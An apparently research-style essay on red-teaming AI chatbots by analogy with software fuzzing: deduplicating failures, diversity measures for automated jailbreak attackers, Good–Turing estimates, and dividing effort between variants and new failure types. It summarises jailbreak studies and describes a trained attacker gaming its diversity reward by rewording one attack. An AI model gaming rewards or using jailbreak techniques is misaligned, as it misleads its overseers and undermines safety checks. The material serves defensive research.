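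By 2020, Google's continuous fuzzing, on more than 25,000 machines, had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. These totals show that the method is productive but don't measure what it missed. The projects' stored seeds are better evidence of diminishing returns. When Böhme and Falk started fuzzing from these seeds, the fuzzer often stopped discovering new behaviour almost immediately, so they had to delete the seeds to have anything to measure.

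Developers also repair the bugs that fuzzing finds, which makes further finds rarer but prevents repeated crashes from the same bug. The chatbot's developers would get the same benefit only if their repair stopped every variant of a dose error, not just the wordings in the report.

A fuzzer cannot detect some failures, however much code it covers. In a commentary printed with the Entropic paper, Fraser notes that researchers made fuzzing tools practical by counting only crashes as bugs. A program that calculates the wrong tax but exits normally therefore passes the test. Similarly, a red team whose automated judge recognises only certain harms will miss the others, whatever rule guides its exploration.

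Companies also pay outsiders for vulnerabilities through bug bounties. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) investigates how these payments drive participation and new discoveries. One idea behind bounties is that they gradually use up the vulnerabilities people can find. If each new bug takes people far more effort than the last, as Böhme and Falk found for fuzzers, this will be slow, and a hunter paid a fixed price per bug will eventually earn more by switching to a new target.

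New participants could then find more bugs than further effort from the old ones would. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and one hunter's methods can reveal only 20 of them, however long she works. A newcomer who uses the same methods adds nothing, but one whose methods can reveal a randomly chosen 20 of the 100 would add 16 new bugs on average. On the related question of how teams divide their time, *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (2020) reports that teams were more effective when they worked breadth-first, spreading their effort over targets instead of going deep into one.

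### When two parties find the same bug

Governments care how often two parties independently find the same vulnerability, because a government that keeps one secret is betting that nobody else will find it. RAND, an American research institute, published estimates of this rate in 2017, as did Herr, Schneier and Morris, but the right figure is still disputed.

The rate of overlap between teams is hard to estimate partly because it depends heavily on which bugs are in the sample. Suppose a program has 10 easy bugs, each of which any competent team has a 90% chance of finding, and 90 hard ones with a 2% chance each. If two teams work independently, the second will find about 75% of the bugs the first team finds. Among the hard bugs alone, the overlap would be 2%.

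The same example shows that duplicates can make a search seem more complete than it is. The two teams together would have missed about 87 of the 100 bugs, but a team that saw three quarters of its finds in the other's report might conclude that they had found nearly everything. Teams' chances of finding a given bug are also rarely independent. If both use the same fuzzer, or the same AI model to hunt for bugs, they will probably share more finds and miss more of the same bugs.

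### What coverage could mean for an AI model

Code coverage works as a guide because a program has a definite set of branches, and a fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code it never runs. But running a line doesn't prove it is safe, since a test that divides 10 by 2 covers the same line as one that divides 10 by 0.

A language model has no equally natural measure of coverage. It performs nearly the same operations for every prompt, and only the numbers change. If a tool like AFL were applied to the code that runs the model, a few prompts would cover almost all of it, whether or not the answers were harmless.

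Researchers therefore tried *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's internal units whose output passes a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Harel-Canada and colleagues, among others, criticised the measure in 2020. It is limited as a guide for a search because a single unit only contributes to a sum, whereas a branch decides which instructions run next, so testers learn little about what the model can do from seeing a unit active once. Counting combinations of active units doesn't solve this, because a thousand units have 2^1000 possible on-off patterns and nearly every prompt would count as new, much as every spot outside the open maze did.

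AI agents that use tools may be an easier case, because the sequence of tools an agent calls is a path that a fuzzer could record. A red team could keep any prompt that produced a new sequence, and spend more effort on prompts that led to rare sequences. This wouldn't help the chatbot reviewer, because wrong doses, stopped drugs and fasting advice all take the same path, in which the chatbot reads a question and writes an answer.

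## Tests of the measures: when are two failures the same?

Every claim that a search found varied failures depends on a rule for deciding when two failures are the same. A poor rule can distort the count, as when AFL reported more than 1,200 "unique" crashes of nm for about a dozen bugs. Software is a good place to test such rules because developers eventually fix most bugs, and a fix shows which crashes had the same cause.

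### Crashes that one repair removes

Suppose a program crashes on any name longer than 64 characters, and a developer adds a length check. The check stops the crash for every long name, so all those inputs revealed one bug. Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, use this as their definition. Two crashing inputs show the same bug if one repair stops both, as long as the repair is as small as possible. (Deleting the whole feature would stop unrelated crashes too.)

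Testers usually need an answer before any bugs have been fixed, so they use quicker rules. AFL compares *coverage profiles*, the sets of steps that inputs take through the code. It counts a crash as unique if it takes a step that no earlier crash took, or skips one that all earlier crashes took. AFL therefore counts a single bug twice when two inputs reach it by different routes.

Another rule compares *call stacks*. The stack at a crash lists the function that was running, the function that called it, and so on. Testers group crashes whose first few entries match, and must choose how many to compare. Suppose a faulty function damages some text and passes it to a second function, which passes it to a third, where the program crashes. Comparing three entries groups these crashes correctly. Comparing five splits them according to which part of the program called the faulty function. Comparing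 only two leaves out the faulty function, and would merge this bug with any other that damages text before the same two functions handle it.

Klees and colleagues checked both rules on cxxfilt, a small tool that makes compiled names readable. They ran 57,142 crashing inputs on 812 successive versions of the program and noted which version stopped each crash. They also used tools that detect memory errors, so they were less likely to mistake a change that only hid a crash for a repair. They found nine repairs, excluding about 100 inputs that still crashed the latest version or stopped crashing for no clear reason.

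| Rule | Groups | Groups per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage profile | 57,044 | about 6,300 |
| First three entries of the call stack | 595 | 66 |
| Repair | 9 | 1 |

The coverage figure is a total across many 24-hour runs, and AFL determined uniqueness separately in each, so the excess within a single run would be smaller. The inputs were also spread very unevenly across bugs, with one bug accounting for 31,103 inputs and another for only two.

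Call stacks also led to undercounting, since about 16% of the stack groups contained crashes from more than one bug. Both crashes from the rarest bug had stacks that also occurred with other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have missed that bug. In a search for rare cases, this is worse than overcounting, which wastes time but doesn't lose any cases.

Overcounting can still mislead people who compare search methods. AFLFast produced far more "unique" crashes of cxxfilt than AFL did, but it found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference was not quite statistically significant. Klees and colleagues leave open whether other programs would show the same pattern.

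### Showing people the least similar failures first

A developer with thousands of crashes may need only an order in which to read them, rather than exact groups. *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (Chen, Groce and colleagues, 2013) ranks failures farthest-first, so each failure on the list is the one least similar to anything listed before it. Core-set methods use the same rule.

This rule had a drawback when used to choose what to check in a pool: it picked odd but harmless items. Here every item is already a confirmed failure, and an odd one may be the only example of its bug. *Fuzzers Need Taming*, a blog post about the work, makes this point about outliers and suggests that clustering software may have been obscuring them.

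Chen and colleagues tested the ranking on a JavaScript engine and a C compiler. They identified the bug behind each failure from later repairs when possible, and otherwise by inspection.

| | JavaScript engine | C compiler, crashes | C compiler, wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct failures to rank | 1,749 | 704 | 1,275 |
| Bugs behind them | 28 | 11 | 35 |
| How much sooner the ranking showed every bug than random order did | 4.6 times | 32 times | 2.6 times |

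A developer who read the first 15 JavaScript failures would have seen 11 bugs, compared with five in random order. The first 15 compiler crashes covered all 11 crash bugs, while in random order it took 491 crashes to cover them. Clustering did worse in all three cases. For wrong output, even the best clustering missed at least 15 of the 35 bugs.

These results come from the best of many distance measures, which the researchers could identify only because they already knew which bug caused each failure. For the JavaScript engine, seven measures did worse than random order. Comparing only the engine's error output worked very well for the first 50 failures, then revealed no new bug in the next 50. Only four of the 28 bugs had an output that identified them, so a developer might have concluded too early that no bugs were left.

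The ranking also depended on shortening each failing test first. An automatic tool kept deleting parts of a test as long as it still failed, which cut the average JavaScript test from over 100,000 characters to 68. Without this step, even the best measure's ranking covered every bug only after 2,276 of the 2,603 original tests. A red team could shorten successful prompts in the same way, so that padding doesn't make one attack look like several. But 23% of the shortened JavaScript tests triggered a different bug from the original, and a shortened prompt might also cause a different failure.

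A reviewer can put known failures at the head of the list before ranking the rest. Chen and colleagues did this with up to five examples of each known JavaScript bug, and the list then led to new bugs sooner than if they had discarded the examples. The chatbot reviewer could do the same with five dose errors.

### Comparing the failures of a model

Red teams mostly use four kinds of rule, which compare words, embeddings, entries in a fixed classification, or the judgements of a language model.

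Word-based rules count shared sequences of words. One common score, Self-BLEU, measures how much each prompt overlaps with the others. Tava used a simpler one, which takes the sets *A* and *B* of three-word sequences in two attacks and calculates

$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This distance started at 0.95 and hardly changed during training, even though the embedding distance between attacks on the same request fell by about half and most attacks came to share a four-word opening. A red team that relied on this measure would have missed the narrowing. A shared opening barely lowers the distance, since two 55-word attacks that share only their first four words have two sequences in common out of 104, which gives a distance of 0.98.

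Embeddings can match sentences that share no words, but may group them by the wrong feature. In Song and colleagues' test, changing the request lowered the similarity of two attacks far more than changing the strategy did. This held for both embedding models and both lists of strategies they tried. A similarity cut-off loose enough to group attacks that use the same strategy on different requests would therefore usually also group attacks that use different strategies on the same request.

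Tava's retention measure avoids this problem because it compares only attacks on the same request. CoFiBreak removes information about the request from the embedding, which helps only if the request is irrelevant to the investigation, as it is for a red team studying jailbreak techniques. The chatbot reviewer may need the request's subject to distinguish a dose error from fasting advice, so removing it could merge two failure types.

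Text length affects embeddings too. Before any training, the average distance in Tava's first study was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of attack pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. Comparing attackers within three length bands removed about a fifth of the measured fall in variety in each run.

In the second study, the same kind of correction removed between a tenth and nearly half of the fall, depending on the version. The share removed also varied between sets of attacks. For the attacker trained alongside a defender, it was 29% in one set and about 5% in a fresh set. Most of the trained attackers' pairs were in the longest band, which left few shorter pairs to compare. The correction may also remove some real narrowing if the attacks grew longer because the attacker had settled on a long template.

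A fixed classification isn't affected by length or wording as long as the labels are right, but it doesn't measure differences within a class. In one of Tava's runs, the sum of the squared shares of the strategy families fell from 0.400 to 0.277, so the effective number of families (one divided by this sum) rose from 2.5 to 3.6. Over the same period, the average distance between attacks of the same family on the same request fell from 0.208 to 0.130. The attacker was using its families more evenly while its attacks within each family became more alike, and either measure alone would have missed one of these changes.

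Wang and colleagues prefer a fixed grid to word overlap and embedding distance, but a classification's labels may depend on another measure. Tava's program assigned each attack to the family whose description was nearest in the embedding, so its family counts aren't an independent check on the embedding distances.

A language model is more flexible as a judge because people can tell it which differences to ignore, such as the name of the drug. CoFiBreak's judge can also give one turn of a conversation several strategy labels, so a mixed attack doesn't have to fit a single class. However, a judge may decide that failure A matches B and B matches C, but that A and C differ. The number of groups then depends on the order in which it compares the failures.

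Agreement between two judge models is evidence that the labels are consistent, but both models may make the same mistake. A stronger test would give the judge pairs of failures whose causes the developers know, and count how often it wrongly splits or merges them.

### When the attacker learns the measure

A weakness in a measure matters more once an attacker earns a reward for scoring well on it. Take the reward that pays for variety only among successes, which is the success rate times (1 + λ × distance). With some invented numbers, the attacker's choices are:

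| Attack | Success rate | Distance | Reward at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack, repeated | 40% | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Known attack, new persona and format | 40% | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Attack on a different weakness | 25% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The reworded attack scores 0.40 + 0.16λ and the new one 0.25 + 0.15λ, so rewording scores higher at every λ. Raising the weight on diversity would only make the attacker vary its personas more. A rule against near-copies may not stop this either, since Tava notes that paraphrases of one template can fall below the cut-off for near-duplicates.

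CoFiBreak combines strategy and distance rewards, which makes this harder, but it could still reward two strategies that exploit the same fault in the target.

To catch this kind of gaming, developers can score the finished attacks with a measure that wasn't used in training, as Song and colleagues did with their separate list of strategies. They can also test a measure before using it as a reward. For example, people could reword one attack 50 times, then write 50 attacks that exploit different known weaknesses. The measure should show clearly larger distances between attacks in the second set. If it doesn't, an attacker trained with it will probably learn to reword the same attack.

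### Repairing the model

The repair test can also be adapted to AI models. To test whether failures A and B have the same cause, developers could:

1. Measure how often A, B and an apparently unrelated failure C occur over many attempts.
2. Train a copy of the model to respond properly to A and its rewordings, without using any examples of B.
3. Measure all three again, and check that the copy still answers harmless requests.
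4. Repeat with a fresh copy, this time repairing B and watching A.

Suppose repairing failure A cuts B's success rate from 60% to 5% but C's only from 55% to 50%. A and B then probably share a cause. If C also drops to 5%, the repair may have made the model more cautious about everything. If repairing A removes B but repairing B doesn't remove A, B may be a special case of A.

The opposite problem is a repair too narrow to remove even close variants. By the later updates, Tava's defenders favoured refusal more strongly than the original model did on every training example in the final check. Yet over the last four updates, 57% to 65% of new attacks on the defender in the main version still succeeded, although more than four fifths of them had the same opening. The defenders' training was very light, and favouring refusal more strongly doesn't mean they refused. But a repair test based on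 such training would probably have classed many near-copies as separate failures.

If one failure survives the repair of another, this is therefore only weak evidence that they have separate causes, unless the repair also stops new rewordings of the repaired failure. Even then, two failures may share a cause only to some degree, because training changes many of a model's behaviours at once, whereas a length check changes one line of code. The test also takes too many resources to run on every pair of failures. Developers could run it on a small sample and then use whichever less demanding measure best predicts the results.

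### Ten finds under three rules

Suppose the chatbot reviewer has found ten dangerous answers. No two of the conversations share a three-word sequence, so a rule based on word overlap gives ten failures. Classifying them by type of harm gives four: wrong doses for children, drugs stopped abruptly, extreme fasting, and alcohol taken with sleeping tablets.

The developers then try two repairs, each on a separate copy of the chatbot. One teaches it to convert a child's weight from pounds to kilograms. The other teaches it to question a dangerous plan even if the user has already decided on it.

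| Finds | Harm | After the weight repair | After the plan repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wrong dose, weight given in pounds | Gone | Still there |
| 1 | Double dose, parent had already decided | Still there | Gone |
| 3 | Drug stopped abruptly | Still there | Gone |
| 2 | Extreme fasting | Still there | Gone |
| 1 | Alcohol with sleeping tablets | Still there | Gone |

There are two failures under this rule. The classification listed one cause under four harms and merged two causes under "wrong doses", so a reviewer who kept only one dose error might have kept the wrong-weight kind and missed the other. The developers need to know that there are two failures to plan their repairs, while a doctor writing a warning for users would find the four harms more useful.

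The choice of rule can also change which search looks better. A second reviewer with only four finds, each needing its own repair, would trail the first by ten to four when finds are counted by word overlap but lead by four to two when they are counted by repair.

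## Dividing a budget between variants and new failure types

Once a team has settled what counts as a new failure type, it must decide how much time to spend looking for one. Suppose the chatbot reviewer is a doctor who needs an hour to write a test question and judge the answer. She can spend the next hour on wrong doses, where half her questions produce another failure, or on a subject nobody has examined, where she has a 2% chance of finding a new type.

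### When a long shot beats another variant

An hour on wrong doses yields 0.5 finds, and an hour looking for new failure types yields 0.02. If every find is worth the same, she should stay with wrong doses until their hit rate falls below 2%, which may never happen if she can keep rewording her questions.

Diminishing returns change the answer. On the logarithmic scale of Nguyen and Garnett, with *m* finds of the known type, a chance *p* of another and a chance *q* of a new type, she should switch when

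$$p\,\bigl[\log(2+m) - \log(1+m)\bigr] < q \log 2$$

With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.02, the right side is 0.0139. The left side is 0.0141 after 34 finds and 0.0137 after 35, so she should switch after 35. For other values, she should switch after roughly 1.44*p*/*q* − 1.5 finds. The choice of scale matters a lot. With a square root instead of the logarithm, she would switch after 156 finds.

The rule is exact only for her last hour. Earlier, finding a new type also gives her a better use for her remaining time. If she has 20 hours left after the discovery and the new type also fails half the time, she should switch after about 12 finds instead of 35.

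She may also have to switch back to the known type. Suppose her 2% is a guess that carries as much weight as 50 checks. After 50 hours of looking for new types without finding one, she should lower it to 1%, and at that rate the known type is the better choice until she has 71 finds.

### Estimating the chance of a new type

I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Their estimate of the chance that the next find is of a new type is

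$$\frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of finds}}$$

If the reviewer has 200 finds and four types have turned up only once, the estimate is 2%.

To see why this works, take a type that makes up a share *s* of all finds. The chance that it turns up exactly once in *n* finds is *ns*(1 − *s*)^(*n*−1). Dividing this by *n* gives *s*(1 − *s*)^(*n*−1). The chance that it is absent from the first *n* finds and then comes next is *s*(1 − *s*)^*n*. These last two values are almost equal for any rare type, so their sums over all types are almost equal too. On average the estimate is too high by at most 1/*n*, or half a percentage point for 200 finds.

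A single estimate can be much further off. A count of four could easily have been one or ten, so the true chance might be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. Across that range, the switch would move from 143 finds to 13. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) proves an error bound that holds for any mix of types, but by its formula the reviewer would need about 255,000 finds to be 95% sure that the estimate is within one percentage point.

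The switching rule also requires the chance per check, not per find. If the 200 finds took 400 checks, she should divide four by 400, which gives 1%. The count depends on how she tells types apart. If she treated every rewording as a new type, all 200 would have been seen once and the per-find estimate would be 100%.

### Why adaptive search spoils the estimate

Good and Turing's method assumes that the finds are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. An adaptive search violates both conditions. Suppose the reviewer follows up each of her four one-off types until she has a second example. No type has now been seen exactly once, so the estimate drops to zero, although the chance of meeting a new type has hardly changed. A greedy search has the same effect because it goes straight to the neighbours of each hit. If a team discards repeats, every type in its records appears once,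 so the estimate is too high.

The source may also change. The attackers that Tava trained switched to a different family of attacks, so an estimate based on their early successes would soon have been out of date. Repairs similarly change what human testers find, because they remove the common failures and leave a different mix.

The reviewer can avoid most of this by choosing some checks at random and counting failure types only among those. But random checks find few failures, so the estimate will be very rough.

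### Choosing where to look

There are often several places to look for new failure types. Bubeck and colleagues were motivated by power grids, where operators have tens of minutes to find which of perhaps 100,000 possible faults could bring the system down. Different engineering assumptions point to different dangerous faults, so operators must decide which source of suggestions to use next.

Their rule, Good-UCB, gives each source *i* the score

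$$\frac{U_i}{n_i} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4t)}{n_i}}$$

Here *n_i* is the number of checks that used source *i*, *U_i* is the number of types that came from source *i* and have been seen exactly once across all sources, and *t* is the number of the current check. The first term is the Good–Turing estimate per check, and the second is a bonus for sources with few checks. The searcher uses the source with the highest score, updates the counts and repeats.

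Suppose the reviewer has made 300 checks from three sources, one of them an automated attacker that is no longer being trained:

| Source | Checks | Types seen once | Estimate | Score with *C* = 0.1 | Score with *C* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User complaints | 200 | 2 | 1% | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| Automated attacker | 80 | 4 | 5% | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Random conversations | 20 | 0 | 0% | 6.0% | 29.8% |

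She uses the attacker next if *C* is 0.1, but reads random conversations if *C* is 0.5, mainly because she has read so few. Bubeck and colleagues used 0.5 in one simulation and found that smaller values seemed better when little was left to discover. Their first proof uses about 4.2, which would make the bonus outweigh any difference between sources of rare failures for a very long time.

If no two sources can produce the same item, always using the source with the most left to discover is provably the best policy on average. Good-UCB can only estimate which source that is, but it performs nearly as well in the long run. A poor choice does little lasting harm, because the searcher can still find the missed items later.

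Dividing checks equally can be much slower. One of their simulations had seven sources, with the share of interesting items halving from one to the next, from 51.2% to 0.8%. By their formulas for very large sources, equal division would take twice as long as the best policy to reach the point where undiscovered interesting items made up no more than 0.8% of any source. Good-UCB also beat equal division in a simulation with overlapping sources, though the theory doesn't cover that case. Two red-teamers who know the same attacks are overlapping sources, and it can be a mistake to use the better one first.

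Good-UCB assigns no value to repeats, so the reviewer can't use it to decide when to stop looking for more wrong doses. But its estimate for her best source is the *q* she needs for the switching rule.

### What more variants are good for

Testing variants shows how often a failure occurs. If 50 representative questions about children's doses produce 25 wrong answers, the failure rate is 50%, give or take 14 percentage points. With 200 questions, the margin is seven points. The questions have to be representative, so 240 dose errors from a greedy search are almost useless for estimating the rate.

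Variants also show when a failure occurs and when it doesn't. If the chatbot gives wrong doses when the child's weight is in pounds and correct ones when it is in kilograms, the developers know what to repair. The questions it answers correctly are as useful here as the failures, although a team that counts only hits would consider the time spent on them wasted.

Finally, variants can be used to train a fix for a known failure. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested defences that were shown a handful of successful attacks, drawn from six strategies for getting a model to answer harmful requests. A language model then wrote more attacks in the style of each example but with other harmful goals, making up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. The strongest defence used these attacks, along with harmless requests, to train a filter to block attacks before they reached the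 chatbot.

With one real example per strategy, the filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average, and that of modified versions by 93.6%. To test whether the variants mattered, Peng and colleagues also trained the filter on only the original examples, repeated until the training set was the same size. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time against this filter, compared with about 1.3% against the one trained on the full set of variants.

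This is good evidence that variants help a repair, but it weakens the case for having an expert find them. The expert supplied only one example per strategy, and a program generated the rest. More real examples did improve most of the defences, and in medicine somebody would still need to check that the program's variants are dangerous. The filter was also never tested on a new strategy, because even the modified attacks were versions of the six it had seen. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and more recent results on how many variants a repair needs are mixed.

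In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), training on 25% to 50% of the available attacks usually worked about as well as training on all of them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares training-set sizes for 1,449 repair methods that automated researchers devised. The better methods for a given failure generally didn't use more data. For hallucination, the best tenth used only about 4% more examples than the worst tenth. The methods also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that adding data to any one of them would be useless.

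Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* that more examples made models safer. In three of the four models, most of the gain came from the first 2,000 examples, while the fourth kept improving steadily. A repair may therefore need thousands of examples, far more than a doctor could write at one an hour.

### What new types are good for

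A defence that developers fit to known attacks can look much stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. Three of the defences had been trained on collections of existing attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. Wallace and colleagues cite this overfitting to a limited set of attack patterns as a reason for training GPT-Red.

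However, these results don't show that the attackers needed new failure types. The attacks that beat the trained defences mostly imitated the system's own instructions, a familiar trick. When a defence only added instructions to the prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without it. Some successful attacks were probably new variants of old types, adapted to a particular defence. This supports searching near a known failure after each repair, as well as elsewhere.

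*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) gives a clearer view of what happens between types. It trained one defence on a growing number of attack families, each produced by a different automated method, and measured how harmful the model's answers still were (0 to 100, lower is safer):

| Families in training | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG only | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
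| + AutoDAN | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| + GPTFuzz | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Adding an attack family to training almost eliminated harm from that family and barely affected the others. The average for PAIR, TAP and FewShot fell only from 32.8 to 29.6 while they were left out of training, then to 7.2 once they were included. If other repairs behave this way, no number of GCG variants would have made up for never having found PAIR. However, this result comes from one defence on one fairly small model.

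New types of failure also appear as models gain abilities. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* gives examples from coding, such as models that recommend nonexistent software packages or output invisible control codes that can leak data. It notes that most content-safety datasets contain few if any examples of such failures. A team that collected only variants of failures already on its list would miss them.

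### The same amount of data, with more variety

The table doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because adding a family may also have added examples. *TRIDENT* (2025) comes closer to separating them. It made three versions of one set of harmful instructions, two disguised with a different single tactic each and one with a mixture of tactics. Llama 3.1 8B was safest after training on the mixture. The paper also found that training reduced the success of tactics that weren't in the training set, which it attributes to similarities between tactics.

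Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues got a weaker result. They trained models on controlled subsets with one to 12 attack styles, or one to six topics, and tested them on styles and topics absent from all the subsets. More variety lowered the attack success rate in some cases, but not significantly, and the amount of data had a stronger effect.

Filters that detect bad behaviour also benefit unevenly from more varied training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) changed only how varied the training data was within a single filter. More variety consistently helped filters recognise scheming, but on other kinds of failure it made little difference or made them worse. In a neighbouring field, *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) found that detectors trained on two kinds of attack resisted a third better than detectors trained on one, though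 the gains were again uneven.

These results could all be explained if variety helps when it happens to put something similar to the test attack into the training set. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) suggests this explanation for its own defender, which struggled with an unfamiliar kind of attack after training against an attacker that had narrowed to a few framings, but the paper doesn't test it. If it is right, finding a new type mainly helps developers repair that type, and they shouldn't count on much protection against types they haven't found. The first example of each type would then be far more useful than the tenth, provided a program can write the later ones.

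### Adding severity and the cost of repair

The switching rule so far treats all types as equally serious and all hours as equally productive. A fuller version compares the value per hour on each side:

$$\frac{p\,w_k\,\bigl[\log(2+m)-\log(1+m)\bigr]}{h_k} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{q\,(w_n \log 2 - c)}{h_n}$$

The weights *w_k* and *w_n* are the severity of the known type and the average severity of new ones. The hours per check are *h_k* and *h_n*, and *c* is the cost of repairing a new type, in the same units as the benefit. This cost appears only on the right side because the developers already have to repair the known type. If repairing a new type would cost more than it is worth, the second value should be zero rather than negative, because nobody has to make the repair.

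Changing one assumption after another moves the reviewer's switch considerably:

| Assumptions | Finds before switching |
|---|---|
| Original example | 35 |
| New types are five times as severe | 6 |
| Checks on new ground also take twice as long | 13 |
| Repair also uses up half the value of a new type | 28 |

The severity of undiscovered types is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Suppose 99 in 100 new types are as serious as a wrong dose and one is 1,000 times worse. The average new type is then about 11 times as severe, and the reviewer should switch after two finds. But a team that had discovered 50 types would have a 61% chance of never having seen the terrible one, in which case it would get the original answer of 35 from its records. So the case for exploring may depend mostly on a judgement about what could go wrong, which the team can't make from past finds.

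Severity can also be a reason to put more of the budget into the known type. If the known failure could kill someone, making sure its repair covers every variant may be worth more than finding several minor new types. Peng and colleagues say that responding quickly to observed attacks suits failures that do little harm each time, but may be inadequate where a single answer can cause great harm. A team needs to find these more harmful types before users do.

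### Fixed shares, phases and adaptive rules

A team can reserve a fixed share of its time for looking for new failure types, alternate between searching for new types and collecting variants, or recalculate the best use of each hour as results come in.

These plans can give different results even when they use the same number of hours. Suppose the reviewer has 100 hours and spends 30 of them exploring new areas. Her chance of finding at least one new type is 45% whenever she spends those 30 hours. If she applies the one-step switching rule from the start, she will typically spend 70 hours collecting 35 dose errors before she explores, which leaves little time to study whatever she finds. If she explores first, she has at least 70 hours left after any discovery. If she explores for three hours in every ten, the time left falls in between.

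A fixed share is the safest plan when the estimates are poor. The team keeps looking for new failure types even if a greedy search has driven the Good–Turing estimate to zero, and if it does so with random checks, those checks also provide a sounder estimate. However, a fixed share doesn't respond to results, so the team will keep spending 70% of its time on wrong doses after it has stopped learning anything from them.

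Developers can fix the known types after each collecting phase, so the next exploring phase doesn't keep running into them. Long collecting phases could make people worse at exploring, since the water-jar students who had practised one method most were the least able to find another. A team could give the exploring phase to different people. An exploring phase can also be too long. When Jiang and colleagues made the whole first half of their drug search random, it found about a third fewer targets than a greedy search, though they counted only hits and not new kinds.

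An adaptive rule should do best when its estimates are right, because it can stop searching an exhausted source at once. But bad estimates also harm it more than they harm the other plans. A reasonable compromise is to allocate a small share of the budget at random, regardless of the estimates, and divide the rest adaptively. The size of the random share should depend on how severe the failures are that the team fears it has missed.

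There is little evidence from studies of how real experts spend their time. Bubeck and colleagues tested Good-UCB only on simulated sources, and Nguyen and Garnett tested diminishing returns on collections with known labels. Nasr and colleagues used an online competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. That is a reason to keep people in the search, but the competition didn't compare ways of dividing their time.

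The closest comparison with human experts is the breadth-first result in *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, but its teams chose between programs, not between variants and new failure types within one system. A direct test would give several red teams the same model and number of hours, randomly assign each team a plan, and count the separate repairs that resulted from their finds, weighted by severity.
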